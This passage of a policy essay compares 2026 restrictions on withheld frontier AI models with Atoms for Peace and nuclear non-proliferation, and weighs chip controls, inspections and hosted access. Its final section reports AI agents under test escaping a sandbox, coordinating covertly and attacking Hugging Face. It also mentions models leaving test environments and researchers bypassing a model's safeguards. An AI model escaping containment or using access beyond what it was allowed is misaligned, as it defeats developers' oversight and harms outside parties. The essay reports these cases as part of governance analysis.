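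The letter did not demand the release of Mythos. Nvidia and Microsoft were Glasswing partners, so they were already using Mythos Preview while they campaigned for other models to be open. Companies can support open weights in general and still want a few dangerous models withheld, but that position will be harder to hold once open models have the same hacking skills as the withheld ones.

### Allies and Pax Silica

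The June order also applied to citizens of allied countries (SiliconANGLE, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*, 2026). Two weeks later the government restored access to Mythos 5, but only for American organizations. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign Glasswing partners.

This was awkward for Pax Silica, the Trump administration's effort to strengthen US-led AI coalitions. The administration announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica on 25 June, while the order was still in force. When Combs's newspaper, The National, asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted the project, a representative replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive".

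But the two aims can conflict, because a country has less reason to rely on American models if Washington can cut off that country's citizens overnight. There is little evidence that allies changed the outcome. In its account of how the order ended, Anthropic credits its work with American officials and Amazon and mentions no request from a foreign government. Diplomacy probably mattered less than in the 1950s, when Eisenhower's advisers feared that abandoning Atoms for Peace would discredit the United States.

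### Prestige and competition with China

American officials often describe AI exports as part of a contest for leadership. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that told the Commerce Department to help companies sell packages of chips, cloud services and models abroad. The order was partly meant to make other countries less dependent on AI from American adversaries. Eleven months later the same department stopped exports of two leading American models. When Lutnick announced their return, he said that the government's work with Anthropic would "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

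The main rivals are Chinese open-weight models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that Chinese companies gave up some revenue by publishing their weights but won trust and users around the world. If American models are unavailable or unreliable, foreign companies can download Chinese ones. Scott cites a Tom's Hardware report that Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models when the open-weights letter appeared. The letter's title suggests that its signers hoped to persuade officials by appealing to national leadership.

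American export policy also tries to slow Chinese developers. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licenses meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers outside China. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to stop distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. In September, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and it blamed Chinese companies.

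These measures seem to be working, at least for now. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed insiders who said the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. It also reports that Z.AI's rival Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its foreign computing power. If Chinese companies do fall behind, American companies can hold a model back for longer before a rival releases something similar.

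On 16 October, China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some very large models. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes one category as models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) or rank among the world's top ten. A ministry spokesperson said the controls were meant to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control.

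The draft would exempt open-source technology already in the public domain, and other exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licenses. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) writes that foreigners could also keep using some hosted Chinese services, but that the plan still creates uncertainty for Indian companies that build on Chinese models. The Chinese government took comments until 15 November, but companies had to start registering covered exports at once.

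Some Chinese companies had become more cautious by November. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their new models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers had used a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, to attack organizations in 14 countries. The companies' caution weakens the argument that American companies must release everything because Chinese ones will. Z.AI did publish the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in August, but only after security reviews and warnings to organizations with vulnerable systems.

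### Pressure for restraint

Some outsiders supported withholding models from the start. On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the independent software developer Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that restricting it "sounds necessary to me". Anthropic's experience since then supports him, since it reported in June that defenders could find flaws much faster than they could check and fix them. Every extra week before attackers get a similar model is therefore useful.

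On 28 July a group of AI company employees, with help from two AI-policy nonprofits, published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that drew more than 1,300 signatures. The employees warned that companies might soon automate AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Scott argues that both July letters would leave private companies in control of AI. He is right about ownership, but the employees, unlike the open-weights campaign, were asking governments to restrain those companies.

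Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic later said that their companies should stop training new models, according to an Axios report summarized in Business Today's *Stop training new models*. They mainly worried that researchers could not reliably control the most capable models even inside the companies. Axios linked unreleased models to several safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic agreed that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe. It also said it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost, and it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

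Late in 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical method of attacking the mathematical problems that protect encrypted data. On 2 December the NSA warned about the discoveries and urged organizations to adopt newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies backed the advice in a joint statement, reported in Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

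Neither Anthropic nor the NSA thought the method was an immediate, widespread threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed but could not yet share all the details. American and British officials want the switch to newer encryption finished by the start of 2031, but Anthropic had expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within a year.

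## Which lessons carry over to a withheld frontier AI

The US government restricted AI models in 2026 through separate orders and requests. Researchers had already proposed more lasting arrangements, in which countries would accept limits on frontier AI in return for its benefits. Several of these proposals took Eisenhower's speech as their starting point.

### Proposals for an AI bargain

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, suggested that the United States and its allies use their lead in AI much as Eisenhower had tried to use the American lead in nuclear technology. Members of the coalition would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes and share its benefits, especially with countries that would otherwise get few. They would also use measures such as export controls on AI chips and cloud computing to keep nonmembers from undercutting the rules. If a member broke the rules,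 the others could expel it and cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

In the 1950s, buyers promised not to build nuclear weapons while the United States, the supplier, built thousands. O'Keefe would put the supplier's own industry under the same rules as everyone else's, which would partly answer Bhabha's complaint that controls bound only the countries that needed help.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how advanced chips could take the place of enriched uranium. An international agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import the best chips. Each chip would have its own identity number in a registry. Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear equipment because fewer companies make them. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has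 between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

It is less clear what members would get in return. O'Keefe lists subsidized use of models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity and cash. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, a blog post, distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. Money and monitored use of an American model are benefits, while unmonitored use of the best models, or a real say in how the United States uses them, would shift power to the recipient. A country asked to stop its own advanced AI work might insist on power, because otherwise the United States could break the deal later and leave it with nothing. Eisenhower's fuel bank failed partly because it required more of Moscow than of Washington.

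Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, co-wrote a two-part study of whether Eisenhower's bargain would work for AI. Her main doubt is that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, so negotiators would struggle to say what countries were giving up. She and her co-author prefer "if-then commitments", under which developers could keep building models until tests showed a dangerous capability that everyone had named in advance.

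### What the critics dispute

According to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the news site Minval published in Russian, people who want to copy the nuclear system give it too much credit. By the article's account, American pressure or high costs stopped several weapons programs, but the governments most determined to get the bomb succeeded.

The national cases and the studies of leverage largely support this. But the article also cites President John F. Kennedy's 1963 prediction that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and there are nine today. Treaties and inspections may deserve only part of the credit, but they may have deterred some governments even though they failed to stop a few determined ones.

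AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) objects to the comparison. It argues that no input to AI is as easy to deny people as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker chips. It also argues that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country either has a bomb or does not. Political scientists therefore could not study the spread of AI by counting the countries that acquired it, as Kroenig and Miller did for the bomb.

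Belfield and his critics disagree less than they seem to. A government that wants to train a frontier model needs a vast number of chips in a few places, and these are hard to smuggle or hide. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips. Export controls on chips therefore work much better against new frontier models than against the misuse of existing ones.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that scholars often use that history to learn what will not work, and that the differences between the technologies can make such lessons clearer. The lessons of Atoms for Peace also need testing against those differences, because some depend on how heavy water and reactors work, and others on how governments bargain.

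### Conditions before export, and inspections after

Canada gave India the CIRUS reactor in exchange for a promise of peaceful use, then tried and failed for two years after India's 1974 nuclear test to get better terms. Once a supplier has handed something over, it has little left to bargain with except future supplies. Belfield's plan accounts for this by requiring a country to satisfy the agency before it receives any chips.

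Negotiators would find it harder to know what to ask for with AI than with reactors. Engineers could estimate how much plutonium a reactor would produce from its power and fuel before construction began. Belfield says AI developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. If-then commitments partly solve this, because negotiators can agree on a dangerous capability as the trigger before any model has it. But the commitments work only if tests detect that capability. Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards despite Anthropic's preparations.

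The rule about conditions applies fully to weights and chips, but less to a model that stays on its maker's computers, because the provider can change the terms after release. Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5 within weeks, whereas Canada could not remotely redesign the CIRUS reactor.

In theory, the case for inspection is just as strong. O'Keefe would combine international inspectors, peer reviews among members, and national intelligence, but he admits nobody knows whether this can work at a cost states would accept. Among the writers Hatz reviewed, Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could manage if they concentrated on chips. Many others are doubtful, because software is easy to hide and changes quickly.

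Even perfect inspection would not settle which uses an agreement allows, as India showed. The agreement for the Tarapur power station gave the United States inspection rights but did not specify whether a "peaceful" nuclear explosion would violate it. AI makes this ambiguity worse, because a defender and an attacker can ask a model to find the same flaw in the same program. A promise to use a model peacefully would therefore mean very little. A workable agreement would have to name forbidden acts, such as breaking into a computer system without its owner's permission, and even then a provider would often have to guess who owned the system.

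Because AI companies decide for themselves what to release, somebody has to check the supplier as well as the customers. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares AI companies' chief executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. Gibbons notes that voters choose the president and Congress can impeach him, while executives answer to investors. "Corporate goodwill is not a sound policy option," she writes, and she wants oversight that covers every developer.

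In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The nuclear precedent fits their view, since Congress put the American atomic industry under a single civilian commission in 1946, more than seven years before Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology with other countries.

### Denial, rival suppliers and time

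Hatz and her co-author warn that restricting chips could deepen political divisions and provoke the race it is meant to prevent. AI Frontiers contributors add that export controls encourage buyers to find substitutes, so controls only gain time, and the main question is how to use it.

The nuclear record supports a modest version of this. The United States lost influence over the British and South African nuclear programs by withholding cooperation, though its refusal did not start either program.

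China's AI industry looks similar so far. It was trying to make its own advanced chips when O'Keefe wrote in 2024. By late 2026, limits on chips and on distillation seemed to be delaying some of its companies' models, though such limits also give those companies more reason to stop depending on American technology. O'Keefe concedes that his plan would be much weaker if China succeeded in making the chips and stayed outside the plan.

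When one supplier refuses a country, a rival can supply it sooner than the country can build its own substitute. Israel turned to France after the AEC set conditions on a larger reactor, and Egypt got its reactor from Moscow. O'Keefe expects China to offer technology with fewer conditions than his scheme would impose. The contributors to AI Frontiers argue that states will have much less need for large stocks of controlled chips if open models only slightly behind the best ones can do most business, criminal and military work.

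That is probably right for most uses, but less likely to be right for finding software flaws. A defender with the better model can find and fix a flaw before an attacker with the weaker one finds it, so even a small lead helps if the defenders use it.

Chip suppliers should find it easier to act together than reactor suppliers did. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies control more than 90 percent of the chip supply chain by value. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90 percent of advanced AI chips. But an agreement among a few governments would cover only chips, and would not stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights of a strong model.

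The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, from the first test in July 1945 to the Soviet one in August 1949. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in May 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The two figures are not directly comparable, and a withheld model may be further ahead than outsiders can tell. Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within a year, and said other models could already do the task behind the Commerce Department's order.

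Even a one-year lead is short compared with the time governments take to reach agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature almost fifteen years after Eisenhower's speech. Japan, a willing customer, took nearly three years to get from a library of technical reports to a tiny working reactor. Belfield expects his proposed institutions to take years or decades. No treaty will be ready in time to govern a particular withheld model, so any international rule has to cover capabilities or chips, which outlast individual models. Until such a rule exists, companies and national governments will decide whether to withhold models, and withholding one will gain them only months.

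The United States learned that its nuclear monopoly had ended when American aircraft detected radioactivity from the Soviet test. A rival that trains an equally capable model and keeps it secret produces no such signal, so a government or company withholding its own model may not learn that its reason for doing so is gone.

### Promises and trained people

Eisenhower's officials promised cheap atomic power before anyone could supply it, and in the 1950s few foreign customers got a power reactor.

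One difference is that the AI product already exists and is easy to deliver. A clinic with an internet connection can use a hosted model the same day, without the operators and years of construction that a reactor needed. Overstating the technology is therefore less dangerous than it was in 1955, although some governments will surely expect economic gains that never come.

The larger danger is that the supplier will break its word. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's aid programs fell short of their aims. An AI supplier can also cut off access in a day, as Anthropic did in June under government orders. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests building trust through small steps that either side can reverse. For example, China might halt an advanced AI program without dismantling it, so that it could restart the program if the United States broke the agreement. According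 to the post, this might fail late in the race. If other governments believed that advanced AI would let the United States break any promise with few consequences, they might refuse any deal.

A reversible arrangement suits a cautious supplier but is less attractive to buyers. A country that runs its hospitals or tax offices on a foreign model will want a guarantee of continued access, like the long-term fuel supply that foreign buyers of American reactors got. A supplier that gives this guarantee loses much of its power to punish misuse.

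Training raises a different difficulty, because a government can recall fuel but not what people have learned. The proposals for sharing AI include expertise, data and new algorithms, which could no more be taken back than the reprocessing papers the United States released in Geneva in 1955. Hymans's work on Yugoslavia gives some reason not to panic about trained people, since many of them left the country or resisted the bomb project, but that reassurance doesn't extend to algorithms.

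With AI, users may also learn skills from the model itself. Lack of practical skill has long been a barrier to making weapons. O'Keefe worries that future models could troubleshoot an attacker's work in progress, so that someone without laboratory experience could carry out a biological attack. If so, a supplier could pass on dangerous skills by selling access, without running a school, and users would keep those skills even if it later withdrew access.

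### Hosted access, copied weights and chips abroad

India's use of CIRUS suggests a useful test for each way of releasing AI. If a recipient gets something for a permitted purpose and uses it for another, can the supplier find out and respond?

| Form of release | What diversion would look like | Who could detect it | What the supplier could take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | a customer approved for defensive work plans attacks, or uses the answers to train a rival model | the provider, from its records | access, at once, but not the answers already given |
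| Copied weights | a holder strips out the safeguards and runs the model privately | usually nobody, until the damage appears | nothing |
| Chips or data centers abroad | the owner trains or runs a forbidden model | inspectors or the operator, if the job is large | future chips and services, but not chips already delivered |

If CIRUS had worked like a hosted model, the Canadians would have run the control room from Ottawa, seen how often the Indian staff changed the fuel, and been able to shut the reactor down. Few suppliers in the 1950s had nearly that much oversight or control of the reactors they exported.

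Even if a model is available only through hosted access, rivals can distill it from its answers, and the provider may not know who its users are. Only the provider sees the records, so other governments have to take its word about what it finds. Their agencies also have to trust an American company with their questions.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to lower the risk further. A supplier could share a model one to three generations old, or one built for a narrow purpose such as health care. It could also filter the model's answers or slow the model down. These choices resemble the AEC's 20 percent limit on enrichment, which gave up some performance for safety.

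An older or narrower model is safer than a strong model with a filter because it has fewer dangerous skills to recover. Fable 5 still has the dangerous skills of Mythos 5 behind its filter, and a clever prompt may bring them out. A filter on a strong model therefore gives far less protection than Strauss's plan to dilute the fuel bank's uranium would have given.

The nuclear comparison is weakest for the release of model weights. Gibbons quotes the *Foreign Affairs* article as saying that nuclear weapons offer "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful model that anyone can use and improve. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian report on that article, stresses that people can copy, transfer and adapt models, while inspectors can track and count bomb material. The Geneva papers are the closest precedent, but their readers still had to build a shielded reprocessing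 plant, whereas someone who downloads weights needs only computers to run the finished model.

Keeping weights secret may not be enough either. Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model, and the owner, who still has a copy, may not notice. Belfield cites a five-level scale of security for AI companies and says that in 2024 none had reached the third level, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Hatz also describes a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concluded that key ideas would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, leaving little time for safety work before rivals caught up.

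RAND, a research institute that compared AI with four earlier technologies, also found that physical and non-physical assets pose different problems for governments. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them much as they count fuel elements, but establishing how the owner uses them is harder.

Belfield reports that governments commonly gave extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that a chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and that the owner of a data center secretly uses 10,000 of them:

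10²⁶ ÷ (10,000 × 10¹⁵) = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

If the center had 100,000 chips and a license to run ordinary business software, its owner could reach the threshold in under four months using a tenth of the chips. Such a center is a plausible modern equivalent of CIRUS, because its official purpose would be civilian but it would have enough spare capacity to serve another purpose.

Belfield describes a method in which auditors could send random chips a coded challenge and check whether they answered in time. A chip busy with other work will answer late. But the test shows only that a chip is busy, as most chips in a commercial data center should be. To learn more than that, inspectors would need trustworthy records of what each group of chips was doing, without reading the customers' data. Undeclared chips are also harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation, according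 to Hatz's review.

The size of frontier training runs would help inspectors, as the size of reactors did. Belfield estimated that by 2030 a frontier model could take 2 × 10²⁹ operations to train, 2,000 times the threshold, and a data center drawing 5 gigawatts, which would be hard to hide. But a recipient that only wanted to run a downloaded model for attacks would need a tiny fraction of the chips, and inspectors would probably never find out.

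A supplier should therefore offer its most dangerous models only through hosted access, and it should treat any release of weights as permanent. The risk from chips sent abroad falls between the two. Chips become outdated, unlike the CIRUS reactor, which made plutonium for half a century, but for a few years their owner can use them much as it likes.

### Models that act outside their instructions

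The nuclear record is least useful for dangers that arise before an AI is released. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, in a "sandbox" meant to be sealed off from the internet. According to Gibbons, the agents set up an unauthorized message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided into teams. They then exploited a weakness to reach the internet and attacked the company Hugging Face to get information that would help them finish their task.

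An AI agent might try to escape its developers' control, which nuclear exports such as heavy water could not do. Accident prevention is the part of nuclear practice closest to this problem. But a reactor fails because of its physics or its operators' mistakes, and engineers can work out most of these failures in advance. An agent can search for weaknesses that its developers have not noticed.

Nuclear safeguards do not help much either, because inspectors look for governments that deliberately divert material. At OpenAI, no customer had broken a promise and nobody had exported anything. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but the model itself can still cause harm while its developers are testing it.

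The Defense Department uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Gibbons thinks that if AI is as dangerous as some experts say, companies should take the same care with their models, but she doubts they can while they make money by distributing those models quickly. For now she wants stricter security around tests, and possibly slower releases and tight limits on models that improve themselves.

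Political support for such rules may be hard to find. Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear bomb could do before governments began to debate controls. The *Foreign Affairs* article notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models leaving their test environments, but that these incidents caused no large-scale harm and are remote from most people's lives. It argues that such reports alone probably won't create enough pressure for lasting oversight.
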